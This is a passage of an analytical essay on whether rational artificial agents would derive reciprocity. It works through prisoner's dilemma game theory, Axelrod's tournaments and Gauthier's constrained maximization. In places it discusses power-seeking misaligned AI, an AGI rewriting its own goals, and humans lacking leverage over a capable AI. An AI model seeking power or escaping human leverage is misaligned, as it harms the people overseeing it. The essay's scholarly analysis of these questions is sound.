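# Whether reciprocity can be derived from first principles for rational artificial agents

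## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An agent reciprocates when it cooperates with those who cooperate with it and withholds cooperation from those who defect. People and some animals act this way. In the sense common to economics and AI research, a rational agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goals best, whatever those goals are. Some people hold that a sufficiently intelligent rational artificial agent would work out for itself that it should reciprocate, without needing to be trained to. If they are right, part of making advanced AI safe gets easier as the systems get smarter.

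François Chaubard's undated essay *Perhaps the Golden Rule is a Nash Equilibrium assuming Sufficient Intelligence* makes one of the boldest versions of the claim. It responds to a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who thinks advanced AI systems may seek power at humanity's expense. A Nash equilibrium is, roughly, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Chaubard first proposes that treating others as you would like to be treated is stable in this sense for intelligent agents who deal with each other over time, because cooperation leaves everyone better off. Chaubard's "strong claim" is that the Golden Rule is the optimal policy, that humans have discovered it, and that AI will discover it too. On this view, the dangerous systems are the ones not intelligent enough to discover it, and Chaubard asks whether making them smarter would be enough to solve the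 problem.

Chaubard supports the claim mostly by analogy. Chaubard takes humans, dolphins, elephants and primates as evidence that empathy rises with intelligence, and expects that an AI built to pursue one trivial goal would also outgrow it, much as Bill Gates moved from software to philanthropy. The argument depends heavily on that expectation, since the obvious objection is that a very intelligent agent might have goals that cooperation does not serve.

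A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, similarly argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with goals unlike ours would probably still cooperate with humans or keep out of their way. Another post, *It's a 'superrational' extension of the proven optimality of cooperation*, extends the claim to rational agents of every size, arguing that any of them may one day meet something stronger.

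### Two reasons to return a favour

Economists distinguish two senses of "reciprocity", and the claim is quite different depending on which is meant. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, calls reciprocity instrumental when a selfish agent returns kindness to sustain a profitable relationship or reputation. Reciprocity is intrinsic when the agent's preferences themselves lead it to give something up to repay kindness or punish unkindness, without expecting any further gain.

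Sobel gives the example of Paul, an executive who loses his job and then spends six months sabotaging the company's files. If Paul's motive were instrumental, he would need some later benefit from the sabotage, and we would expect less of it from an older man with less future to protect. If his motive were intrinsic, his age should hardly matter, but whether his boss had any choice about firing him should matter a good deal.

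Experiments with people have found intrinsic reciprocity. Jason Collins's online chapter *Reciprocity* describes a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. Responders tend to reject $2 when the proposer could have offered $5, but to accept $2 when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. The money is the same in both cases, but the proposer has treated the responder differently.

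A derivation from rationality could establish instrumental reciprocity but not, at least directly, intrinsic reciprocity, because a rational agent starts from its preferences and works out how to satisfy them. This limits the claim's value even if it is true, since an agent that reciprocates because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AGI might have an instrumental reason to rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining. Paul's case shows why that could make sense. Employers would treat workers better if they knew that fired workers always retaliate, so a worker could gain from being disposed to retaliate, even though the retaliation itself brings nothing. An agent able to edit its own preferences could give itself such a disposition, but the edit would have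 to serve its old goals. Chaubard expects something much stronger, that an intelligent agent would see its old goal as futile, and offers no argument for that beyond the human examples.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play such a game 100 times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to confess and implicate the other. In the version below, the agent's payoff is listed first in each cell.

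| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for being exploited (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Many writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, which is less than R, so two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

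Suppose the players meet once. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates cooperation. The partner faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the single-round game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Promises exchanged beforehand do not change this if nothing enforces them. Letting the partner see the agent's move before choosing does not help either, because a partner who sees cooperation gets 3 by reciprocating and 5 by defecting.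 The agent can foresee this, so it defects too.

### What the payoffs stand for

Players do not have to be selfish to face a prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains, payoffs represent everything a player cares about, which may be anything. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give the example of two charitable funds in a prisoner's dilemma, each with $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund therefore does better by spending its money on street cleaning, whatever the other fund does. But if both give a dollar to global warming, the result is worth 4 units to each fund, compared with only 3 if both spend that dollar on their own towns.

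A shared goal does remove the dilemma. If both players care only about the sum of the numbers in each cell of the table, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each of them, one-sided defection 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperation is best whatever the other does. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley 1999) makes the general point that players who rank the outcomes identically cannot face a prisoner's dilemma, since the game requires them to disagree about who should be exploited. They may still have trouble coordinating if there are two good outcomes and neither player can tell which one the other is aiming at.

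But the remedy is fragile. Tilley describes two people who give equal weight to their own gain and the other's, so they agree on how to rank all outcomes. If each instead gives 45 percent of the weight to their own gain and 55 percent to the other's, a dilemma can reappear, because both are so keen to give money away that they end up with $19 each when they could have had $20.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example that is more worrying for AI. Two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the whole is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 loses one unit of quality but gains two of bonus, so it gets 10. The same reasoning applies at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both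 to choose 0. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals arbitrarily close to the common goal, but the equilibrium stays at 0. So a derivation of reciprocity cannot rely on AI agents wanting nearly the same things.

### Playing again

In a repeated game, the same players meet again, so each can respond to what the other did last time. How much this matters depends on the continuation weight, δ, which is how much the next round counts relative to this one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines patience with the chance of meeting again. John Nash pointed out in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that a fixed chance of the game ending is equivalent to a fixed rate of interest on payoffs, so one number can cover both. If there is a 95 percent chance of another round and the agent values a payoff one round away at 95 percent of the same payoff today, δ is about 0.9.

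With δ = 0.9, steady mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9)² + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while steady mutual defection is worth 10.

Taken literally, the Golden Rule requires an agent to cooperate whatever its partner does. Two agents that follow it are not in equilibrium, however intelligent they are and however often they meet, because either could collect 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 instead of 30 by defecting in every round. Chaubard's claim could hold only if "Golden Rule" means something conditional, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

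### Permitted, best reply, required

Even for the conditional version, "reciprocity is rational" can mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim is that rationality permits reciprocity, meaning that reciprocity is one equilibrium among others. If two players each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever, sticking to this strategy is worth 30 to each. Defecting now yields 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a total value of 5 + 9 = 14. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who tried cooperating would get 0 instead of 1 in that round and change nothing afterwards.

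A stronger result is that reciprocity is the best reply given certain beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is either a reciprocator of the unforgiving kind just described or someone who always defects. Reciprocating earns 30 against the reciprocator and 9 against the defector, while always defecting earns 14 and 10. Reciprocating therefore has the higher expected payoff if the agent gives its partner more than a 1 in 17 chance of being a reciprocator. This result depends on which kinds of partner the agent considers possible. An agent convinced that its partner will cooperate regardless does best to exploit it.

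The strongest result would be that reciprocity is the only rational choice for any agent, whatever its beliefs and goals. One way to establish this would be to prove that an agent contradicts itself by refusing to reciprocate.

Chaubard starts from the weakest of these and ends near the strongest. The term "Nash equilibrium" in the title implies only that reciprocity is permitted. Chaubard later calls it an "optimal policy" that every sufficiently intelligent agent will adopt, which is close to saying that it is required. The essay gives no argument that leads from the first claim to the second, and most of the serious work on the question consists of attempts to supply part of one.

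### What a derivation has to assume

No argument gets reciprocity out of intelligence alone. Each has to supply seven premises, openly or otherwise.

1. The agent's goals must include something that cooperation can advance. If intelligence and goals vary independently, as many AI safety researchers hold, high intelligence does not guarantee this.
2. The payoffs must reward mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Where one side's gain is always the other's loss, there is nothing to cooperate about.
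3. The agent must expect future contact, or have some substitute for it. Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of a game without repetition is nuclear war.
4. The agent must be able to observe what its partner did, or it has nothing to make its own conduct conditional on.
5. It must hold suitable beliefs about the partner. A player has no reason to follow even an equilibrium strategy unless it expects the others to follow theirs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on game theory.
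6. The partner must have leverage, the ability to make the agent better or worse off depending on how the agent treats it. In the table, a partner that stops cooperating costs a cooperating agent 3 points. If the partner's response cost the agent nothing, the threat of it would give the agent no reason to behave.
7. The agent needs a decision theory, a rule for choosing among acts. The argument for defecting in a single round uses causal decision theory, which picks the act with the best expected effects and treats other agents' choices as fixed. Logical decision theory is a family of rules that choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself can reach opposite answers under the two.

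The Effective Altruism Forum post relies on a premise that is easy to miss. Its evidence concerns how "mutually-powerful agents" come to coexist, which requires each side to have leverage over the other. Humans may not have that leverage over a very capable AI.

### Evolution and training

Agents could come to reciprocate through evolution as well as through reasoning. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that reciprocity can get started in an uncooperative population, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once established. Their work covers bacteria as well as primates, so it doesn't depend on the players' reasoning. Reciprocity can spread simply because strategies that score higher leave more descendants.

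This weakens Chaubard's main evidence. Humans may well have converged on something like the Golden Rule. But if selection produced this convergence over a very long history of living in small, interdependent groups, it is weak evidence of what a mind without that history would conclude by reasoning. The third source of reciprocity is training. Developers can reward an AI system for cooperating, or train it on text in which people repay favours, and the system may then reciprocate without having derived the rule from first principles.

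These sources are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour, and economists have faced a similar problem when studying people. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2014) observe in *Does Instrumental Reciprocity Crowd out Prosocial Behavior?* that a player in a repeated game cannot tell whether a partner's kindness is calculated. They had subjects play a two-round trust game and told only some of them that a second round was coming, so the others could not have been generous in the first round for the sake of the second. Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, studied sacrifices in a game with no fixed end and found them broadly consistent with selfish, forward-looking play, though past kindness also had a subtler influence. The problem is harder with a language model, because its training text contains both examples of people returning favours and the game theory that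 explains why doing so can benefit them.

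## The argument from repeated interaction

According to an old argument, self-interest leads to reciprocity because an agent that will meet the same partner again has something to lose by cheating it today. The biologist Robert Trivers put this in evolutionary terms in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), where he imagined a man who has a one in two chance of drowning unless a stranger jumps in. The stranger runs a one in twenty risk of drowning, in which case both die. If the rescue is a single event, the stranger takes that risk and gains nothing. But if the two later swap places and the rescue is returned, each has exchanged a one in two chance of death for two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten overall.

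A man who accepts rescue but never rescues anyone does even better than men who rescue each other. Trivers argued that helping can survive natural selection only if cheats later suffer for cheating, for instance because the people they cheated refuse to help them again.

Ten years later Axelrod and Hamilton restated the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod developed it further in a 1984 book, also called *The Evolution of Cooperation*, whose players pursue their own interests and cannot make enforceable threats or promises. They can only recognise each other and remember how past rounds went. Axelrod's typical case is the US Senate, where members help colleagues and expect help in return. Early observers described Washington as full of deceit, and Axelrod argues that we can explain the later cooperation without supposing that senators became more honest.

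The players must also not know when the game will end. According to Axelrod (2000), uncertainty about the end gives both players an incentive to develop cooperation, whereas a known last round gives them a reason to defect in that round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the start.

### How much the future must matter

Suppose both players use permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

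R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

This condition rules out defecting and never returning to cooperation. It is not very demanding, because if δ is just the chance of another round, a δ of 1/2 means the players meet only twice on average.

Tit for tat punishes more mildly, and so it has to deter a second kind of cheating. An agent can defect, cooperate in the next round while its partner retaliates, and then find itself back on good terms. Over those two rounds it gets T + δS, compared with R + δR for cooperating throughout. Cheating in this way does not pay if

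δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

An agent might also alternate between defection and cooperation forever. This repeats the same two-round comparison, so the threshold is the same.

A partner using tit for tat responds only to the agent's last move, so at any moment it is about to either cooperate or defect, and the agent's best plan needs only one response to each. Because tit for tat starts by cooperating, only three plans need comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or defect whenever the partner is about to cooperate and cooperate whenever it is about to defect. Axelrod and Hamilton used essentially this reasoning to show that tit for tat is stable when the chance of meeting again is high enough. The table gives the total value of each plan against tit for tat.

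| Agent's plan | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Always defect | 5.7 | 6.5 | 14.0 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 6.0 | 7.8 | 26.3 |

At δ = 0.6, permanent retaliation would keep the agent cooperating, but tit for tat would not, because alternating between defection and cooperation is worth slightly more to the agent than always cooperating. At δ = 0.9, both strategies comfortably sustain cooperation.

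These thresholds apply when everyone already reciprocates, and leave open how reciprocity could begin. At δ = 0.9, a lone player of tit for tat among players who always defect gets 9 from each match, while the defectors get 10 from each other, because the lone player gets one point less in the first round. Axelrod and Hamilton's answer was that reciprocity could begin in a cluster. If a few newcomers use tit for tat and meet one another in a fraction *p* of their matches, they average 30*p* + 9(1 − *p*), which is more than 10 when *p* exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Clustering does not help defectors invade a population of reciprocators in the same way, because defectors who meet each other still get only 10.

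### Axelrod's tournaments

None of this determines how an agent should play against strangers who might be using any strategy. To find out, Axelrod invited game theorists from five disciplines to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that cooperated at random half the time. Each program played all the others and a copy of itself. Each match lasted 200 rounds, according to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), and the program with the highest average payoff won. The winner was tit for tat, the simplest program in the tournament, submitted by Anatol Rapoport.

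Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that these entrants could learn from the first tournament, and some of them tried to improve on tit for tat. Rapoport resubmitted tit for tat, and it won again.

The payoffs in the second tournament were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as here. To stop programs from exploiting a known last round, Axelrod drew match lengths from a distribution in which each move had a 0.346 percent chance of being the last. Every pair played five matches, averaging 151 rounds each. The ending rule corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, so the tournament tested reciprocity under very favorable conditions.

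Tit for tat cannot outscore its partner in any single match. It defects only after the partner has defected, so it finishes either level or 5 points behind. It won because it did well with nearly everyone, while more aggressive programs lost points through mutual defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributes its success to four traits. Tit for tat is nice, meaning it never defects first. It retaliates when the partner defects, and it forgives, returning to cooperation once the partner does. It is also clear, so the partner can work out what it is doing and adapt.

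### What a tournament can and cannot show

A tournament win shows that a strategy did well against the particular strategies in that tournament. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters. The researchers got the surviving Fortran code for all 63 strategies (the 62 entries and the random one) running on modern machines, and repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but tries to escape from cycles of retaliation, won 31 percent, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner by chance.

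Knight and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if Axelrod had received between one and four more entries, drawn from a library of 209 other strategies. Tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of these tournaments, depending on how many entries were added. But when they put all 272 strategies into one tournament, tit for tat did not make the top sixteen. Borufsen's entry did best among the originals, in sixteenth place, and most of the strategies above it were ones that researchers had trained by machine. These cooperated with each other and exploited weaker strategies.

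Knight and colleagues attribute tit for tat's original success to the programs it played against. The average program in Axelrod's second tournament cooperated 75 percent of the time, partly because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that would cooperate well with tit for tat. The result can be very different when the other programs are less cooperative. The online textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* presents a tournament with five strategies, including one that always cooperates. The strategy that always defects wins, and tit for tat comes third.

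No strategy is best against every partner. At δ = 0.9, the best reply to permanent retaliation begins with cooperation, while the best reply to a partner who always cooperates begins with defection. An agent must choose its first move before seeing any of its partner's moves, so no strategy can be a best reply to both. Even against tit for tat, an agent does not need to play tit for tat itself. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate in every round, which any nice strategy does against it.

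Axelrod's four traits have held up only in part. According to *Direct Reciprocity*, Glynatsi and colleagues studied 45,600 tournaments in 2024 and found that his advice does not generalise. In newer advice, Knight and colleagues still recommend reciprocating both cooperation and defection, but they also accept cleverness and recommend being a little envious and adjusting to how cooperative the other players are. A rational agent would presumably want to make that adjustment anyway. On this evidence, reciprocity looks like a good rule of thumb, but the exact form it should take depends on who else is playing.

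### Why punishing can be a mistake

Tit for tat has a more basic problem as a theory of what rational agents do, because it relies on a threat the agent may not want to carry out.

Suppose two agents both use tit for tat, with δ = 0.9, and one of them defects once. The other should now retaliate. But the offender is about to copy its victim's last move, which was cooperation. So if the victim retaliates, it gets 5, then 0 when the offender retaliates in turn, then 5 again, and so on, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. If the victim cooperates instead, both return to cooperation at once and the victim gets 30, about 3.7 points more than it gets by retaliating.

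This result does not depend on choosing δ = 0.9. Retaliation pays only if T + δS ≥ R + δR, which means δ ≤ 2/3. Tit for tat deters cheating only when δ is at least 2/3. So for any δ above 2/3, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter cheating, but carrying it out does not pay.

Setting δ at exactly 2/3, where the victim is indifferent between retaliating and cooperating, does not rescue the strategy. Suppose both agents defect in the same round. Under tit for tat they then defect forever, which at this δ is worth 3 to each. An agent that instead cooperated until its partner followed would get 0 once and then 3 in every later round, which is worth 6. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. With these payoffs, two players using tit for tat are not in such an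 equilibrium at any δ.

This matters especially for the claim about highly rational agents. If a partner knows that such an agent will always do whatever serves it best from now on, the partner can predict that the agent will let an offence go, so the agent's threat to retaliate won't deter the partner.

Permanent retaliation avoids this difficulty. Once one player has defected, each expects the other to defect forever, and an agent that expects defection gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The threat is therefore credible. However, both players would gain by agreeing to start again, and a player who expects such an agreement has less to fear from defecting.

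A better repair is to make the offender accept its punishment. In a variant called contrite tit for tat, a player that defected without provocation cooperates in the next round while its victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. At δ = 0.9, the victim gets 5 + 27 = 32 by punishing, compared with 30 by overlooking the offence. The offender gets 0 + 27 = 27 by accepting the punishment. If it resists by defecting for one more round, it gets 1 and then faces the same punishment, for a total of 25.3. Both players therefore have a reason to carry out the punishment, but they need to agree about which of them defected without provocation.

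### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real agents sometimes make a move they did not intend or misread their partner's move. If both play tit for tat, one such error makes them take turns defecting. When one player defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and the first retaliates in the round after that. Each then averages 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. A second error may restore cooperation or leave both defecting.

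*Direct Reciprocity* gives a formula for the long-run payoffs of strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, and we can use it to calculate how much mistakes lower the payoffs of two tit-for-tat players. If each player makes the wrong move with a small probability *e*, it cooperates with probability 1 − *e* after its partner cooperates and *e* after its partner defects. In the long run, each player cooperates with probability *e*/(2*e*) = 1/2, however small *e* is. All four outcomes become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

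That claim depends on the phrase "in the long run", because rarer mistakes take longer to do damage. If δ = 0.9 is only the chance of another round, a pair of agents will play about ten rounds on average, and at an error rate of one in a hundred they will usually finish before either makes a mistake. The problem is serious for agents that interact many times, and the argument from repetition is otherwise strongest for those same agents.

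The obvious response is to forgive some defections. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and cooperates with probability *q* after defection. If *q* is too high, the partner can exploit the strategy. A partner that defects once gains 2 points now and, with probability 1 − *q*, loses 3 points in the next round. A very patient partner gains nothing by defecting as long as 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 2, so *q* can be as high as 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the limit is lower, about 0.26, because the loss comes a round later and is discounted.

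Forgiving a third of defections is enough to repair nearly all the damage. With errors on one move in a hundred, the same formula gives two generous players a cooperation rate of about 97 percent and an average payoff of 2.97. But a hostile partner can exploit this generosity. A player who always defects averages 1 per round against tit for tat and 2.33 against the generous version, which is still less than the 3 available from cooperating.

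Other forgiving rules have weaknesses of their own:

- Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner that defects in every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 4.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. After one mistaken defection, two such players both defect once and then both cooperate again. With these payoffs, however, always defecting against it is worth 31.1 at δ = 0.9, slightly more than the 30 from cooperating.
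- Contrite tit for tat ends a feud if the player who slipped knows that it slipped. If the error was a misreading, each player thinks the other started it, and contrition does not help.

Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with errors on 1 percent of moves. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the ranking changed a great deal. Borufsen's program fell to tenth place but still finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues note that their rerun is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have made their programs more forgiving if they had known about the errors. In a separate tournament without errors, which combined Axelrod's field with a later collection of strategies, generous tit for tat with *q* = 0.33 came third, one place above tit for tat.

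### What the argument needs

A derivation of reciprocity needs seven premises, and the one about decision theory is the easiest for this argument to satisfy. Defecting today causes the partner to defect tomorrow, so an agent that considers only the effects of its acts has a reason to cooperate. The argument also doesn't require any particular goals, provided that cooperation advances them and the payoffs reward it.

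Future contact is a harder condition to satisfy, because an agent must meet the *same* partner again. Phelps (2016) points out in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* that as a group grows, an agent is less likely to meet any particular member again, and its memory of each one becomes less useful. Tit for tat alone then cannot prevent free-riding. Agents can compensate by sharing reputations, so that an agent that cheats one partner loses the help of others, but they must then rely on reports as well as their own memory. An artificial agent that deals briefly with millions of people would face the same problem unless somebody kept track of its conduct.

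The models also assume that agents play the same game every round. Sandip Sen's 1996 paper on software agents, *Reciprocity*, objects that some real favours take more time and effort than others. If A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs and then asks B for a two-hour drive to the airport, B has to agree if it follows tit for tat. Sen proposes that agents keep a running balance of help given and received, and become more willing to help as the balance moves in the other agent's favour.

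Unequal stakes also make defection harder to deter. Suppose that defection pays more than the usual 5 in one exceptional round, and everything else stays the same. At δ = 0.9, an agent facing permanent retaliation loses 18 points of future benefit if it defects, so it cooperates unless defection pays more than 21. Against tit for tat, it can defect and then accept one round of punishment. It loses only 2.7 points that way, so it gains by defecting whenever defection pays more than 5.7. A long record of returning favours in ordinary rounds is therefore weak evidence of what a self-interested agent will do when the stakes are high.

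The partner needs leverage too, since the only threat in any of these calculations is to withdraw cooperation.

That leaves beliefs, which determine how strong the conclusion can be. The thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 prove that rationality permits reciprocity, since an agent whose partner uses one of these strategies cannot gain by deviating. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, and the derivation doesn't establish which of the two an agent should expect. The argument is stronger if the agent thinks its partner may well be a reciprocator. The 1 in 17 chance that justified permanent retaliation in the earlier example is also enough to justify tit for tat. The argument's main strength is probably that such a small chance is enough.

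But the argument doesn't show that reason requires reciprocity. An agent that defects because it is certain its choices won't affect whether its partner cooperates makes no logical error. It may be wrong about its partner, but it could only find that out by observation.

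## The argument from agents that can read one another

Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile because the partner can respond later. A partner that could see in advance how the agent chooses could respond even in a single encounter, by cooperating with agents that return cooperation and defecting against all others. An agent would then do better by being one that returns cooperation. This requires each side to see the rule behind the other's move and make its own choice depend on that rule. Seeing only the move does not help, for the reason given earlier.

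The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in the 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. Gauthier contrasts a straightforward maximizer, which does whatever gives it the best outcome given what it expects others to do, with a constrained maximizer, which does its part in a cooperative plan whenever it can count on the others to do theirs, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the plan is the one the players would have agreed on if they had bargained rationally and could have signed binding contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan is for both players to cooperate.

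### How well agents must recognise each other

Gauthier assumes that agents are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition they have.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and get R each. Otherwise both defect and get P. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, it takes the other for one of its own kind with probability *q*. It then cooperates and gets S, while the straightforward maximizer gets T. Otherwise both get P. The expected payoffs are therefore

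constrained: P + *rp*(R − P) − (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S)

straightforward: P + *rq*(T − P).

The constrained disposition does at least as well when *rp*(R − P) ≥ *rq*(T − P) + (1 − *r*)*q*(P − S). Dividing both sides by *rq*(R − P) gives

*p*/*q* ≥ (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − *r*)(P − S)/(*r*(R − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). So *p* must be at least 2.5 times *q* if half the population is constrained, 6.5 times if a tenth is, and 51.5 times if one in a hundred is.

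Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other 90 percent of the time and mistake a straightforward maximizer for another constrained maximizer 30 percent of the time. When constrained maximizers make up half the population, they earn an average of 1.75 per encounter, and straightforward maximizers earn 1.60. When they make up a tenth, they earn 0.91 and straightforward maximizers earn 1.12. At these recognition rates, constrained maximizers do better only if they make up at least a third of the population.

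The model slightly understates the payoff from constraint, because it ignores cases where only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. They would then get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5, but the model gives each of them 1. No such correction helps when *r* is zero. Gauthier accepts that in a world of "Fooles", his name for straightforward maximizers, "it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". An agent surrounded by straightforward maximizers therefore has no reason to become constrained, however clearly it reasons.

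With perfect recognition, *q* is zero, so constrained maximizers lose nothing against straightforward maximizers and gain whenever they meet each other. Constraint is therefore the better strategy, however rare constrained maximizers are.

### Whether the disposition justifies the act

Even if an agent benefits from being disposed to cooperate, it may not benefit from actually cooperating. Suppose the partner moves first, sees that the agent is constrained, and cooperates. The agent now gets 3 if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, and its choice can't change what the partner has already done. Why should it cooperate and accept the lower payoff?

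Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to have. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) argues that this fails because, once the partner has cooperated, the disposition most worth having is the straightforward one. By Gauthier's own test, the agent should then drop its constraint and defect. It could avoid this by making its constrained disposition permanent, and it would have a good reason to do so, since partners will not trust a disposition that the agent can drop. But permanence explains why the agent cooperates without making cooperation rational. MacIntosh concludes that to make the disposition permanent is to have "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

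MacIntosh prefers to read becoming constrained as acquiring a new preference for cooperating with those who share that preference. The gain from defecting here is T − R = 2, so an agent that values such cooperation at more than 2 points maximizes by cooperating. Cooperating is then rational, but the agent is no longer constraining itself, and two such agents who recognise each other are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. On this reading, the argument's conclusion is that a rational agent should edit its goals so that it values reciprocity for its own sake, if partners can see the edit.

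Whether this makes the new preference rational is open to dispute. Jordan Howard Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, holds that whether we gain by having a preference is a separate question from whether it is rational. He imagines someone who wants wealth and is sure that only people who do not want it ever get it. The desire is self-defeating, but wealth is still worth wanting for what it makes possible.

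A more practical objection is that *appearing* constrained would be more advantageous still. A straightforward maximizer that passes for constrained gets 5 from every constrained maximizer it meets. If constrained maximizers come to accept these impostors as readily as they accept each other, *p*/*q* falls to 1, and the condition fails for every *r* because the right-hand side is never below 2. So constraint is advantageous only while constrained maximizers accept each other much more readily than they accept impostors. According to Sugden, Gauthier's case that they do rests on informal speculation about how translucent people are and how common constrained maximizers are.

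Sobel argues that even full transparency is not enough to show that reciprocity is rational. Gauthier has each agent choose its disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed, but others may choose theirs in response. Sobel also gives an example with three players, one of whom is known to be a straightforward maximizer. The other two, who are constrained maximizers, expect 3 each if they cooperate despite the third player's defection, and 2 each if everyone defects. They therefore cooperate, and the third player benefits even though they know it will defect. Recognising a defector protects an agent only if the agent can exclude the defector from the benefits of cooperation.

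Sugden defends Gauthier on pragmatic grounds. He points out that calling cooperation rational doesn't contradict game theory, provided that payoffs describe what a player would choose in decisions involving no other rational agent. This leaves open how the player should choose when other rational agents are involved. Gauthier holds that "Become a constrained maximizer" is good advice to a person living among reasonably just people, that it remains good advice if others follow it too, and that everyone is better off if everyone follows it. Sugden thinks the recommendations of a theory of rational choice should let people do at least as well as they manage without it, and that constrained maximization meets this standard.

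This is a reasonable defence of the disposition for people who already live among cooperators. It does less to support the claim that any sufficiently rational agent would arrive at reciprocity, because whether the disposition is rational depends on who else is around. In the terms used earlier, Gauthier has shown that constraint is a best reply given certain beliefs about *r*, *p* and *q*.

### Danielson's artificial players

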